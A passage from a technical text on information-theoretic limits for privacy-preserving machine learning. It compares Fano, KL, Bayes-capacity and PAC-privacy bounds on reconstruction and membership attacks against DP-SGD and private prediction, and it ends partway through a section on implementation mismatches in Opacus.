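If a model reveals at most 1.2 bits about a patient's record, as in the running example, an attacker's chance of finding out what the record contains depends on how many values the secret could take. Suppose each record includes a genetic profile with 1,024 equally likely values, which is 10 bits. A blind guess is right about 0.1 per cent of the time. An attacker who gets at most 1.2 bits from the model can be right no more than 19 per cent of the time.

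### Fano's inequality and a sharper bound

Let X be a secret with M possible values, Y everything the attacker sees, and s the probability that the attacker's best guess from Y is right. Imagine telling the attacker the true value in two parts. The first part is whether the guess was right, which has an entropy of h(s) bits. If the guess was wrong, the second part names one of the M − 1 other values, which takes at most log₂(M − 1) bits on average. Together the two parts remove all the uncertainty that Y left, so

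$$H(X\mid Y) \le h(s) + (1-s)\log_2(M-1).$$

This is Fano's inequality. If all values are equally likely, the left side is log₂ M − I(X;Y). Since h(s) is at most 1 and M − 1 is less than M, it follows that

$$s \le \frac{I(X;Y)+1}{\log_2 M}.$$

For 1.2 bits and 1,024 values, this gives 2.2/10, or 22 per cent.

A sharper bound comes from writing mutual information as a single KL divergence. It is the divergence between the real joint distribution of X and Y and an imaginary one in which X and Y are independent but each keeps its own distribution. In the real case the guess is right with probability s. In the imaginary case Y is useless, so the guess is right with probability at most p, the success rate of the best blind guess. Asking only whether the guess was right is a form of processing, which cannot increase the divergence. Hence, whenever s is at least p,

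$$s\log_2\frac{s}{p} + (1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-p} \le I(X;Y).$$

The left side is the binary KL divergence between the attacker's probability of success after seeing the model, s, and before seeing it, p. With p = 1/1,024 and a limit of 1.2 bits, s is at most 19 per cent. Both probabilities are for the same attacker, so p must account for whatever the other records already reveal about this one.

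The 1.2-bit limit alone cannot guarantee that an attacker succeeds less than 19 per cent of the time. An algorithm that publishes the true profile with probability 0.19, and a random wrong one otherwise, leaks exactly 1.2 bits, and an attacker who guesses the published profile is right 19 per cent of the time.

If the values are equally likely, the binary KL bound is the same as Fano's inequality before simplification. Otherwise, either can be tighter. If one profile has probability one half and 1,023 others share the rest, Fano's inequality limits success to 62 per cent. The binary KL bound gives no limit in this case, because going from 50 to 100 per cent takes only 1 bit. If a million profiles are possible but 1,024 of them carry almost all the probability, Fano's inequality gives a limit of 61 per cent, because it counts all million profiles, while the binary KL bound still gives 19 per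 cent. Both bounds are valid, so a trainer can quote the smaller.

The binary KL bound also applies when an approximate guess counts as success. If an attacker only needs a patient's age to within two years, and the best blind guess achieves that 10 per cent of the time, then under a limit of 1.2 bits the attacker can succeed at most 63 per cent of the time.

Differential privacy also limits the attacker's success directly. The attacker is at most e^ε times as likely to name a given profile as if the patient's record had been absent. Without the record, the guess is independent of the profile, so it is right with probability at most 1/M. The probability of success is therefore at most e^ε/M. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023) recovers this bound as a special case of its own. For the running example's ε of 6, the bound is 39 per cent, ignoring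 δ, which would add only 0.001 percentage points.

### Fano's inequality in machine learning

Guo, Sablayrolles and Sanjabi (2022), in *Analyzing Privacy Leakage in Machine Learning via Multiple Hypothesis Testing*, use Fano's inequality to help trainers choose ε. Their informed adversary also knows part of the target record and must name the missing attribute exactly. They measure advantage, which is the gain over the best blind guess divided by the largest possible gain. They use the Rényi divergence to limit the mutual information, then find the largest success rate that Fano's inequality allows.

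The paper's main conclusion is that the privacy parameter can grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of possible values. As an illustration, it reports the same advantage for a membership attack at 1 nat and an attack on a ten-digit number at 23 nats. But membership contains 0.69 nats and a random ten-digit number about 23, so both limits are large enough to reveal the whole secret, and the bound permits an advantage of 1 in each case. At 11.5 nats, the attacker could still name the number 53 per cent of the time.

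The method works much better when the mutual information is known precisely. For a secret with ten equally likely values released through randomised response, Guo and colleagues calculated the information exactly, and their bound matched the success of a simulated attack. They also fitted a linear model that predicts patients' doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, and added Gaussian noise to its weights. One input was a gene with three variants, the most common of which occurred in 36.7 per cent of patients. At a noise level that kept the predictions useful, the attacker's advantage was at most about 0.1, so an attacker could name a patient's variant at most 43 per cent of the time, even though ε was about 2.

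In a third test, Guo and colleagues used DP-SGD to fine-tune the language model GPT-2 on one sentence that ended in a token chosen at random from 50,256. The attack picked the token whose likelihood had risen most. Its success stayed well below their bound, which permitted an advantage of about one half at 6 nats. They suspect that the Rényi limit is too loose, and the reference-distribution argument for DP-SGD supports this. They count 2T/σ² nats for T steps, but training can leak at most T/(2σ²) nats about a record's content. This reduces their 6 nats to 1.5, or 2.2 bits, which limits the attacker's success rate to at most 18 per cent.

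### Approximate reconstruction

Exact guesses are a poor model of attacks on images, where a blurred but recognisable face is already a breach. Rate-distortion theory gives the smallest average error that a limited number of bits allows. For a single number X, an estimate X̂ and a mean squared error D,

$$I(X;\hat X) = h(X) - h(X\mid\hat X) \ge h(X) - h(X-\hat X) \ge h(X) - \tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e D),$$

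where h now denotes differential entropy. The first inequality holds because knowing the estimate cannot make the error more uncertain, and the second because a normal distribution has the largest entropy for a given variance. Rearranged, and extended to a record of m numbers,

$$D \ge \frac{m}{2\pi e}\,2^{2(h(X)-I)/m}.$$

If X is one normally distributed measurement, I bits can reduce an attacker's typical error by a factor of at most 2^I. An attacker who knows that patients' blood pressure has a standard deviation of 15 could, at best, use 1.2 bits to reduce the typical error to 6.5. If the record holds 100 independent measurements, 1.2 bits can reduce the overall error by less than 1 per cent.

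Earlier lower bounds on reconstruction error applied in practice only to unbiased attackers, whose estimates are right on average for every possible record. *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in Private (Deep) Learning* (2022) derives two such bounds and acknowledges that real attackers use prior knowledge and are unlikely to be unbiased. Bourne and Allison point out that, for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, a biased attacker who ignores the model and guesses mid-grey everywhere has a mean squared error of at most ¼, far below the value of 1 that the 2022 paper labels perfect privacy.

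Their own bound covers every attacker. It combines the accountant's limit on leakage with an estimate of the entropy of the data, and compares the result with the error of the best guess made without the model, which is the average image. A ratio of 1 means that the model did not help the attacker at all. Two technical steps make the entropy usable:

- Pixels take whole-number values and so have no finite differential entropy. The analysis adds Gaussian noise to the image and later subtracts exactly the error that the noise caused. The model never sees this noise.
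- Nobody can estimate the entropy of a whole image from a few tens of thousands of samples. Bourne and Allison mix the pixels together with a rotation, cut the result into blocks of at most 32 numbers, and bound the error of each block separately.

The table gives their results for ε = 8. Each ratio is a lower bound at 95 per cent confidence.

| Dataset | Leakage limit (bits) | Smallest average error, relative to the guess without the model | Accuracy (%) | Accuracy without privacy (%) |
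|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.8 | 0.75 | 97.0 | 98.9 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 1.8 | 0.71 | 65.5 | 90.5 |
| CelebA (faces) | 1.8 | 0.70 | 95.7 | 97.1 |
| ImageNette (larger photographs) | 2.1 | 0.68 | 60.3 | 77.9 |

On CelebA the bound was still 0.513 at ε = 16, where the limit on leakage is 5.1 bits and accuracy was 96.1 per cent. This combination of protection and accuracy was possible partly because the task, telling men's faces from women's, was easy. On the two photograph datasets, ε = 8 reduced accuracy by between 17 and 25 percentage points. The bound falls quickly beyond ε = 16. At ε = 32 it is 0.13 on three datasets and zero on ImageNette, and at ε = 64 it is zero on all of them.

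When the method measures error in pixels, it certifies a ratio of only 0.87 to 0.91 even with no leakage, because real images are not normally distributed and the entropy estimate needs a safety margin. A ratio of 0.70 should therefore be compared with a maximum of about 0.9.

### How close attacks come to the bound

To test the bound, Bourne and Allison attacked a deliberately simple model whose gradient for a record is the record itself, so computing the gradient loses no information about the record. The attacker subtracted the other records' gradients from each noisy update and compared the remainder with tens of thousands of other images. The reconstruction was the average of these images, weighted by how well each explained the updates.

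On CelebA, when one step that used every record leaked 2.89 bits, the attack's error was 0.88 times the error of guessing without the model. When the same leakage came from 100 steps at a sampling rate of 0.02, the ratio was 0.94, because the attacker did not know which steps included the target. The lower bound on this ratio was 0.63.

To find the source of the gap, one experiment replaced DP-SGD with a release designed to help reconstruction. The release sorts faces into 2^R groups of similar images and publishes only the group number, which reveals at most R bits. With 3 bits, an attacker who answers with the group's average face gets an error of 0.77, compared with a lower bound of 0.62. Counting only the information actually revealed about each block of numbers raises the bound to 0.77 as well.

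Almost all the slack for this release therefore comes from counting the record's full leakage against every block, as if an attacker could use the same 3 bits on each block in turn. The remaining gap to 0.88 arises because DP-SGD's bits are less useful to the attacker. They describe a noisy gradient spread over many directions, while a group number is chosen to give as much information as possible about the picture.

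The guarantee applies to the average error over both people and noise. At leakages up to 0.72 bits, between 9 and 40 per cent of the individual targets had errors below the bound. This is consistent with the theorem, but it means that 0.70 is not a guarantee for any one patient's scan.

### A small average can hide total disclosure

The most serious objection to a limit in bits is that mutual information is an average. Consider an erasure channel that publishes a patient's genetic profile with probability 0.12 and otherwise publishes nothing. It leaks 0.12 × 10 = 1.2 bits, the same as the algorithm that publishes the true profile 19 per cent of the time and a random wrong one otherwise. The erasure channel gives the attacker a lower success rate, about 12 per cent, but whenever it publishes a profile the attacker knows that the profile is right, whereas the other algorithm never leaves the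 attacker more than 19 per cent sure. If the hospital used the erasure channel once for each of its 100,000 patients, it would reveal about 12,000 profiles with certainty.

In the running example, DP-SGD is far from either extreme, though the figure of 1.2 bits alone doesn't show this. If the 1,024 possible profiles produce gradients in unrelated directions, the attacker needs about 6.9 nats of evidence for the right profile to be half sure of it. The privacy loss has a mean of 0.86 nats and a standard deviation of 1.31, so the evidence reaches that level in fewer than one run in 100,000.

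A limit that holds for every data distribution protects unusual patients, whose exposure could be hidden by an average over the whole population. For example, an algorithm could publish a patient's profile whenever it is one of 108 particular values and otherwise print nothing. Averaged over all 1,024 profiles, it leaks 1.2 bits, but it always exposes the patients with those 108 profiles. The accountant's limit excludes this algorithm because the limit must also hold for a population made up only of such patients, about whom the algorithm reveals 6.8 bits each. The limit still doesn't protect patients from an unlucky run, in which the random noise happens to hide less than usual.

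### Bayes' capacity and maximal leakage

Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, propose a different measure for attackers who try to recover a record. Bayes' capacity is the largest factor by which seeing the output can multiply the chance of guessing the secret in one try. For a channel with discrete outputs it is

$$\sum_y \max_x \Pr[y\mid x].$$

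For each output, the sum uses the input that makes that output most likely, which is also the best guess if all inputs are equally likely. The logarithm of this capacity is called maximal leakage. No prior belief gives a larger factor, and the limit still holds if the attacker wants only some feature of the secret or accepts a close guess.

For the genetic profiles, the erasure channel has a Bayes' capacity of 124 and the algorithm that often publishes a wrong profile has one of 195. Multiplying these by 1/1,024 gives the exact success rates of 12 and 19 per cent. The maximal leakages are 7.0 and 7.6 bits, although the mutual information is 1.2 bits in both cases. Bayes' capacity ranks the erasure channel as safer, even though that channel sometimes publishes the true profile and leaves the attacker certain of it. The measure takes the worst case over secrets and prior beliefs, but it adds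 up over outputs, so it does not reflect how certain the attacker becomes after any one of them. Pure differential privacy does limit that certainty, because it caps the privacy loss of every output. The algorithm that often publishes a wrong profile satisfies ε = 5.5, and the erasure channel satisfies no finite ε.

For DP-SGD, the usefulness of Bayes' capacity depends on the size of the secret. One step at σ = 1 on a model with a million weights has a capacity of about e^1000, or 1,440 bits of maximal leakage, compared with 0.72 bits of mutual information. (Biswas and colleagues' formula for Gaussian noise gives 2 for a signal of zero length, where the answer must be 1, so its first term needs halving.) A limit of 1,440 bits doesn't restrict an attacker who is guessing a 10-bit profile. It is extremely strong for a one-megabyte image made of random bits, because the attacker would have to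 guess the other eight million or so bits correctly. Fano's inequality gives a much weaker limit of about one chance in five million of reconstructing the same image exactly.

Biswas and colleagues tested Bayes' capacity on small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. They compared Gaussian noise with noise that turns the gradient to a random nearby direction without changing its length. At equal ε, an attack that reconstructs images from gradients worked better against one kind of noise than the other, while mechanisms with equal Bayes' capacity gave similar reconstruction errors. Biswas and colleagues call the ε guarantees for the two kinds of noise comparable but omit the proof. *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning* later converted both to a common definition, and ε still did not track reconstruction success.

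### Closed-form limits for DP-SGD

Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference*, take the worst case over prior beliefs and use advantage as the measure of success. An attacker's advantage is largest when two equally likely secrets remain, so it is enough to study the two that are easiest to tell apart. Cherubin and colleagues then replace the complicated distribution of the noisy gradients with a single normal distribution and obtain

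$$\text{advantage} \lesssim \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{q\sqrt T}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right),$$

where erf(x/√2) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −x and x. The formula is much faster to evaluate than a numerical accountant. In the running example q√T/σ is 1 and the advantage is 0.68, so an attacker choosing between two secrets would be right 84 per cent of the time. The more exact calculation for a yes/no attribute gave 86 per cent. The closed form is slightly too low because it drops an error term, which grows as the noise shrinks, and Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it for σ below 1.

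For the 1,024 genetic profiles, an advantage of 0.68 would allow the attacker to succeed 68 per cent of the time. This is a much weaker limit than the one from 1.2 bits, because the advantage bound also has to cover an attacker who has already narrowed the profiles down to two.

Cherubin and colleagues also give a tighter bound for attribute inference. At each step, the trainer recomputes the gradients of the records in the batch with every possible value of the attribute and notes the largest difference. The bound uses this measured difference instead of the worst case that clipping allows. It depends on the data and can reveal whether someone's record was in the training set, so Cherubin and colleagues recommend keeping it private wherever membership is sensitive.

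### Calculating success from the whole privacy loss distribution

Hayes and colleagues bound the attacker's success without summarising the training run in a single number. Suppose the attacker has a list of M equally likely candidates, and each candidate has a set of outputs that lead the attacker to name it. These sets do not overlap, so training without the record gives an output in each set with probability 1/M on average. Naming a candidate is then like declaring a record present with a false alarm rate of 1/M. The attacker's average success cannot exceed the detection rate of the best test with that false alarm rate.

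In the running example, the test is roughly equivalent to telling apart two normal distributions with unit variance and means 1.31 apart. For 1,024 candidates, the detection rate is about 3.7 per cent. The table compares this with the other limits for the same run, and its last column uses the normal approximation.

| Equally likely values | Blind guess (%) | Limit from 1.2 bits (%) | Limit from ε = 6 (%) | Limit from the whole distribution (%) |
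|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6.25 | 54 | none | 41 |
| 1,024 | 0.098 | 19 | 39 | 3.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001 | 8 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The limit from bits is tighter than the limit from ε for secrets with few possible values, but looser beyond about 2,500 values. The limit from bits shrinks only with the logarithm of the number of values, because it must also hold for an erasure channel that leaks the same 1.2 bits by occasionally revealing the whole secret. A trainer who knows the sampling rate, the noise and the number of steps should quote the last column. The limit from bits is useful when a different algorithm produced the release, or when the release combines several computations and only their leakages are known.

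Hayes and colleagues checked that the direct calculation is close to what attackers can achieve. They fine-tuned the last layer of an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every record in every batch and gave the attacker ten candidate images. At each step, the attacker removed the known records' contribution from the noisy update and measured how well each candidate's clipped gradient lined up with the remainder. After the last step, the attacker chose the candidate with the highest total. The success rate nearly equalled the calculated limit at ε = 1, 10 and 100. An older bound based on Rényi divergence did not limit the success rate at ε = 10 or 100.

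They then held the guarantee fixed at ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ and varied the sampling rate, using 100 steps, ten candidates and whatever noise the guarantee required. With a sampling rate of 0.01, the limit on the attacker's success rate was about 20 per cent, and the attack reached 15 per cent. With a sampling rate of 0.99, the limit was about 35 per cent and the attack reached 32 per cent. A blind guess is right 10 per cent of the time, so the attack's gain over guessing was more than four times as large at the higher sampling rate, even though ε and δ were the same.

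The limit in bits ranks these two schedules correctly. By the accountant's formula, the leakage is roughly 0.1 bits at the lower sampling rate, which limits the attacker's success to about 25 per cent, and 0.6 bits at the higher rate, which limits it to about 46 per cent.

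## Choosing the noise to meet a limit in bits

The calculations so far start with the noise multiplier and give the limit in bits. A trainer who has already decided how much an attacker may learn needs to start with the limit and find the noise multiplier. For example, the hospital might want to cut the running example's limit from 1.2 bits to 0.5 bits, which would lower an attacker's best chance of picking the correct profile from 1,024 equally likely ones from 19 to about 9.5 per cent.

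### Running the accountant backwards

The accountant adds up one divergence per training step, and each divergence falls as the noise multiplier σ rises. Exactly one σ therefore uses up a given budget, and a numerical search can find it. A budget of 0.5 bits is 0.347 nats, or 3.47 × 10⁻⁵ nats for each of the 10,000 steps. At a sampling rate of 0.01, the one-step divergence equals this value at σ ≈ 1.37.

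Solving the small-q formula for σ gives a good starting value without any integral. For a budget of κ nats,

$$\sigma \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ln\left(1+\dfrac{2\kappa}{Tq^2}\right)}},$$

which is 1.38 here. The small-q formula slightly overstates the leakage in this range, so the error is on the safe side.

| Limit for one record (bits) | Noise multiplier needed | Approximate ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|
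| 1.2 | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.37 | 3.6 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The first cut in the budget takes little extra noise because leakage falls very quickly with σ when σ is near 1. Further down the table, a tenfold smaller budget needs about three times the noise.

The hospital could also reach 0.5 bits while keeping σ = 1. It could stop after about 4,100 steps, or it could keep the batch size and the number of steps and collect about 156,000 records instead of 100,000, so that each record enters fewer batches. Doubling the batch size helps only a little and doubles the computation. The noise multiplier has to rise to 2.5, which leaves the noise in the average gradient 25 per cent higher than in the original run, compared with 37 per cent if the batch stays the same.

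If five trial runs on the protected records share the 0.5 bits equally with the final run, each of the six runs needs a noise multiplier of about 3.0. Bourne and Allison add a step to the inversion for trainers who care about images. The trainer picks the smallest reconstruction error they can accept, uses the entropy of the data to find the largest leakage compatible with that error, and solves for σ.

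### What the extra noise costs in accuracy

The accuracy lost to privacy depends much more on where training starts than on the exact privacy budget. For image classifiers trained from scratch, *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) gives the best published private results as 72.3 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1 and 43.3 per cent on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. The paper's own networks reach 97.4 and 84.0 per cent without privacy. A network first trained on public ImageNet photographs reaches 94.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1.

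Fine-tuned language models behave like the pre-trained image classifier. *PACZero* (Ertan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites results for a differentially private method that fine-tunes the 6.7-billion-parameter model OPT-6.7B to tell positive from negative film reviews. Its accuracy is 94.6 per cent at ε = 6 and 93.8 per cent at ε = 2. The change from 1.2 to 0.5 bits in the running example falls inside that range of ε, so a trainer who starts from a good public model might lose a percentage point or less. This is a guess, because the task and schedule are different.

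The loss is steeper at low ε. On the smaller OPT-1.3B, Ertan and colleagues found that one private method did no better than chance at any ε they tried below 1, and that the best private run at ε of 1 or less reached 86.9 per cent.

Bourne and Allison's face classifier lost only 0.4 points when its limit fell from 5.1 to 1.8 bits, which is close to a best case.

### PAC privacy

DP-SGD adds enough noise to hide a gradient of the maximum length that clipping allows, in any direction, even if no real record produces one. In 2023 Hanshen Xiao and Srinivas Devadas proposed fitting the noise to how much the output actually varies. They called this PAC privacy, after the "probably approximately correct" guarantees of learning theory.

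Let S be the secret, M(S) the algorithm's output as a list of numbers, and B Gaussian noise. Let Σ_M be the covariance matrix of the output as S varies, and Σ_B that of the noise. The mutual information satisfies

$$I(S;M(S)+B) \le \tfrac12\ln\det\left(I+\Sigma_M\Sigma_B^{-1}\right)\ \text{nats}.$$

This is the Gaussian-channel limit again. If the noise lines up with the principal directions of the output, the right side is a sum of terms ½ ln(1 + λᵢ/vᵢ), where λᵢ is the output's variance in direction i and vᵢ is the noise variance there. To meet a budget of κ nats, the person who holds the data proceeds as follows:

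1. State a distribution for the secret, such as a random half of the available records.
2. Draw a secret from it, run the algorithm with its random seeds fixed, and record the output. Repeat many times.
3. Compute the covariance of the recorded outputs and its principal directions.
4. Set the noise variance in each direction to

$$v_i = \frac{\sqrt{\lambda_i}\,\sum_j\sqrt{\lambda_j}}{2\kappa}.$$

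5. Draw the real secret from the same distribution, run the algorithm on it and release the output plus the noise.

Since ln(1 + x) is at most x, the limit is at most ½ Σ λᵢ/vᵢ, which equals κ for this choice of vᵢ. This choice has the smallest total noise variance of all those that make the sum equal κ.

A covariance estimated from a finite sample may be wrong. The original algorithm therefore adds a small margin to every estimated variance so that the budget holds with a stated confidence, as Zhang and Vorobeychik (2025) describe in *Breaking the Gaussian Barrier*. If the estimated directions are too close to separate, the algorithm uses equal noise in all of them.

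The method treats the algorithm as a black box, so it needs no proof of how far one record can move the output. For most modern training algorithms, nobody can prove a tight bound on this movement. The saving in noise can be large when the output barely changes from one secret to another. Suppose 128 image classifiers, each trained on a different half of the data, all label a photograph "cat". The covariance is zero and the label needs no noise. If eight of them label it "dog" instead, the output varies in one direction only. A limit of 2⁻⁸ nats (0.0056 bits) then requires noise with a standard deviation of 3.9 in that direction, and the released label differs from the real model's label 43 per cent of the time. The released label is always "cat" or "dog", because the other labels have no variance and get no noise.

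PAC privacy does not always need less noise. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients whose ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, picks a random half in secret and publishes their average age. The average has a standard deviation of about 0.15 years across possible halves, and PAC privacy needs noise of the same size to meet a limit of 0.5 bits. If ages lie between 0 and 100, replacing one patient moves the average by at most 0.02 years, so limiting ρ to 0.5 bits takes noise of only 0.024 years. PAC privacy needs about six times as much because its limit covers the whole choice of patients together. It is the better choice when the worst-case effect of one record is unknown or far larger than any effect that occurs in practice.

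### Where the guarantee stops

The guarantee depends mostly on the stated distribution. The applications below all build 128 overlapping subsets from a fixed pool of records, with each record in exactly 64 of them. The secret is which subset the trainer used, so it holds 7 bits. The guarantee holds even against an attacker who already knows the pool and all 128 subsets.

An attacker who doesn't know the pool may learn about it from the output, and no budget limits that. Ertan and colleagues call this distributional leakage and leave open how much an outsider could recover. In the hospital's case, the guarantee hides whether training used a given scan, but not that the hospital holds the scan or what the scan shows. It also does not protect against the informed adversary of DP-SGD, who knows which other records were in the subset and so can look up the subset and see whether the target was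 in it.

*Adaptive releases.* When a service answers many queries about the same secret, users can choose later queries after seeing earlier answers. Fitting each answer's noise to the original distribution is then not enough. Suppose only one of the 128 models would answer "dog" to some query. The variance under the original distribution is small, so the noise is small too. But if earlier answers have narrowed the candidates to that model and one other, equally likely, the variance is about 32 times as large and the noise is far too weak.

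Earlier fixes either let the total limit grow with the square of the number of releases or set the noise for the worst belief an attacker could hold, which brings back the noise that differential privacy requires. Zhu and colleagues instead track what an ideal attacker would believe after each answer and fit the next answer's noise to that belief. They prove that the budgets then add, so T answers at b nats each reveal at most bT nats, however the attacker picks the queries. The method requires listing every possible secret, which is why it uses 128 subsets rather than 2ⁿ. It also requires training 128 models and running all of them on every query.

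*Outputs that are not Gaussian.* The determinant formula treats the output as normally distributed. Zhang and Vorobeychik show that it overstates the leakage by exactly the KL divergence between the true distribution of the noisy output and a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The formula is therefore exact only if the noisy output is normal. For an output that is −1 or 1 with equal probability and noise of standard deviation 0.25, the formula gives 2.04 bits, although the output contains only one bit. The overstatement shrinks quickly as the budget gets smaller, so it matters most for budgets of one bit or more.

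Residual-PAC privacy instead measures the uncertainty about the secret that remains after the release. The noise comes from a game in which one player picks the noise and tries to keep it small, while the other tries to infer the secret from the noisy output. At the equilibrium, the remaining uncertainty exactly matches the target. In the paper's experiments, this gave better accuracy than the original PAC algorithm or differential privacy at the same level of privacy. But if the second player is a trained network that infers badly, the remaining uncertainty looks larger than it is and the noise comes out too small.

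### Private prediction

Zhu and colleagues applied their method to classifiers that users can access only through an interface, which returns only labels. The table shows test accuracy in per cent.

| Dataset | All data, no privacy | Half the data, no noise | 2⁻⁸ nats per query | 2⁻³² nats per query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income | 87.4 | 87.2 | 86.7 | 85.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 95.8 | 93.5 | 87.8 |
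| CIFAR-100 | 84.0 | 77.8 | 75.6 | 56.1 |
| IMDb film reviews | 87.1 | 85.1 | 84.5 | 69.1 |

With a limit of 2⁻³² nats per query, a million queries reveal at most 0.00034 bits in total, and an attacker who starts at even odds can correctly guess whether a record was in the subset at most 51.08 per cent of the time. With a limit of 2⁻⁸ nats per query, the attacker's success rate could be as high as 91 per cent after only a hundred queries.

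On CIFAR-10, accuracy falls only from 87.9 to 87.8 per cent when the budget shrinks from 2⁻¹⁶ to 2⁻³² nats. Queries on which all the models agree use none of the budget, and on the others, even at 2⁻¹⁶, the noise makes the answer a near-random pick among the labels that some model chose. A trainer who can accept 87.9 per cent therefore has little reason to choose 2⁻¹⁶ over 2⁻³². The method works badly where models trained on different halves of the data disagree, as on CIFAR-100.

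The attacks suggest that loose budgets can leak membership in practice. At 2⁻¹² nats per query, optimal inference from the answers correctly identified every record's membership after 600,000 queries. At 2⁻²⁰ nats, its accuracy was only 52.5 per cent after a million queries, although the bound had become useless long before then. The attacks used the pool's own records as queries, and better-chosen queries might reveal more.

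PAC privacy's 87.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is far above the 72.3 per cent of DP-SGD trained from scratch at ε = 1, but the comparison overstates PAC privacy's advantage. DP-SGD's result allows the weights to be published, and its guarantee protects the content of every record. Zhu and colleagues list ε values beside their budgets, but the two are equivalent only in how far they limit guessing membership.

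They also trained a model that could be published. The private classifier labelled 210,000 public images, revealing at most 0.00005 nats in total. They discarded the doubtful labels and trained a new network on the remaining 40 per cent. It reached 91.9 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than the private classifier. By the data processing inequality, the new network reveals no more about the choice of subset than the labels did.

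### Fine-tuning with one-bit updates

PAC privacy is hard to apply to training because a covariance matrix for billions of weights is infeasible to compute. Ertan and colleagues avoid the matrix by releasing one bit per step. The trainer picks a public random direction, measures how each record's loss changes when the weights move a little either way along it, and averages the changes over each of the 128 subsets. The sign of each average determines whether to step forwards or backwards. If all 128 signs agree, the trainer keeps that sign, which uses none of the budget. Otherwise, the trainer passes the real subset's sign through a channel that flips it as rarely as the budget allows. The exact mutual information is easy to compute for one bit, so this method avoids the overstatement of the Gaussian bound.

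At a budget of zero, the channel outputs the sign that most subsets give, regardless of the real subset. The table gives results for OPT-6.7B, fine-tuned on about 1,000 records. The differentially private rows come from the strongest competing method.

| Guarantee | Film review accuracy (%) | Question answering (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| PACZero, 0 bits | 91.6 | 77.1 |
| PACZero, 0.48 bits | 91.4 | 76.7 |
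| PACZero, 0.98 bits | 92.2 | 75.8 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 2 | 93.8 | 82.9 |
| Differential privacy, ε = 6 | 94.6 | 83.3 |

Differential privacy scores higher here, by two points on reviews and about six on questions. PACZero does better only at tighter guarantees. On OPT-1.3B it reached 90.1 per cent at zero bits, against 86.9 per cent for the best differentially private run at ε of 1 or less.

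"Zero bits" means that the model reveals nothing about which subset of the pool the trainer drew, because the draw had no effect on the model. Every step evaluates every record in the pool, and the majority sign is close to what training on the whole pool without privacy would use. Ertan and colleagues confirm this with nine membership attacks, none of which did better than chance at separating the chosen subset from the rest of the pool. The attacks don't test whether an attacker could tell that a record was in the pool.

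There is a much weaker limit on that too. The starting weights, the directions and the step sizes are public, and each step adds only one sign, so 1,000 steps can reveal at most 1,000 bits about all 1,000 records together. If the records are independent, a stranger learns at most one bit about each, on average.

### Generating text

A chatbot's answer counts as hundreds of releases, because each token it writes becomes part of the next query. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* handles this with 128 small adapters on the language model GPT-2 Small, each trained on a different half of about 2,000 Wikipedia articles. The adapters vote on every token, and how much they disagree determines how much noise is added. All 128 agreed at 83 per cent of positions.

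Fine-tuning on all the articles without privacy raised next-token accuracy from 38.2 to 43.9 per cent. At 2⁻³² nats per token, the private system reached 42.4 per cent, which is 74 per cent of that gain. Most of the shortfall came from training on half the data. The chance of guessing membership correctly is again at most 51.08 per cent after a million tokens. PMixED, a differentially private method that blends private models with a public one, kept at most 56 per cent of its possible gain at a matching limit, and between 1 and 3 per cent by a million tokens.

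With only 128 secrets, the leakage can be computed from the ideal attacker's remaining uncertainty. It came to about 17 per cent of the amount counted against the budget, probably because unanimous tokens reveal nothing but are still counted in full.

The paper also shows what such a budget fails to cover. In its experiment, adapters whose subsets contained a planted string were forced to reproduce it. At a tight budget, an attacker could no longer tell whether the real subset contained the string, but the system still emitted it about equally often in either case. A chatbot with such a guarantee could therefore still reveal a patient's phone number.

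### Which method for which release

Running the accountant backwards is the right method if the trainer will publish the weights or if the secret is a record's contents. Its limit holds for every distribution of the data, even against someone who knows all the other records. It is also simpler, since it needs one training run and no simulation. Starting from a good public model makes the accuracy loss tolerable at a limit of around half a bit.

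PAC privacy suits a narrower case, where the trainer keeps the weights private, the attacker wants to know whether training used a given record, and models trained on different halves of the data mostly agree. It also covers algorithms that DP-SGD cannot, such as decision trees or a whole pipeline that includes its own tuning, provided the trainer has enough compute to run the algorithm 128 times. It is unsuitable when the pool itself is sensitive, as a list of cancer patients would be.

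Under DP-SGD, a budget of 0.5 bits limits what the whole run reveals about one record's content to someone who knows all the other records. Under PAC privacy, the same budget limits what the outputs reveal about which subset was chosen, and it still allows an attacker to guess a record's membership correctly 89 per cent of the time. Useful PAC budgets are thousands of times smaller than this.

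## Checking a real training run against the model

The limit of 1.2 bits for the running example applies to a program that sums clipped gradients, adds fresh Gaussian noise and fills each batch by independent random draws. The code a hospital runs can differ from this program without affecting the loss curve or the accuracy. Some differences are harmless, but with others the proof of the published limit no longer applies.

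### Dividing by a number that depends on the record

DP-SGD divides the noisy sum by a divisor before updating the weights. If the divisor is a fixed public number, such as 1,000, the update depends only on the noisy sum, so by the data processing inequality it reveals no more about the training data than the sum does. If the program computes the divisor from the training set, it uses the data again without noise, and the inequality no longer guarantees that limit.

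*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD*, from May 2026, traces the divisor through successive versions of Opacus, Meta's library for private training. With n records and sampling rate q, the default settings were:

| Opacus version | Divisor | When removing one record changes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.13 | Actual batch size | Whenever the record was in the batch |
| 0.14 to 0.15 | qn | Always |
| 1.0 to 1.5.4 | qn rounded down | Only if qn crosses a whole number |

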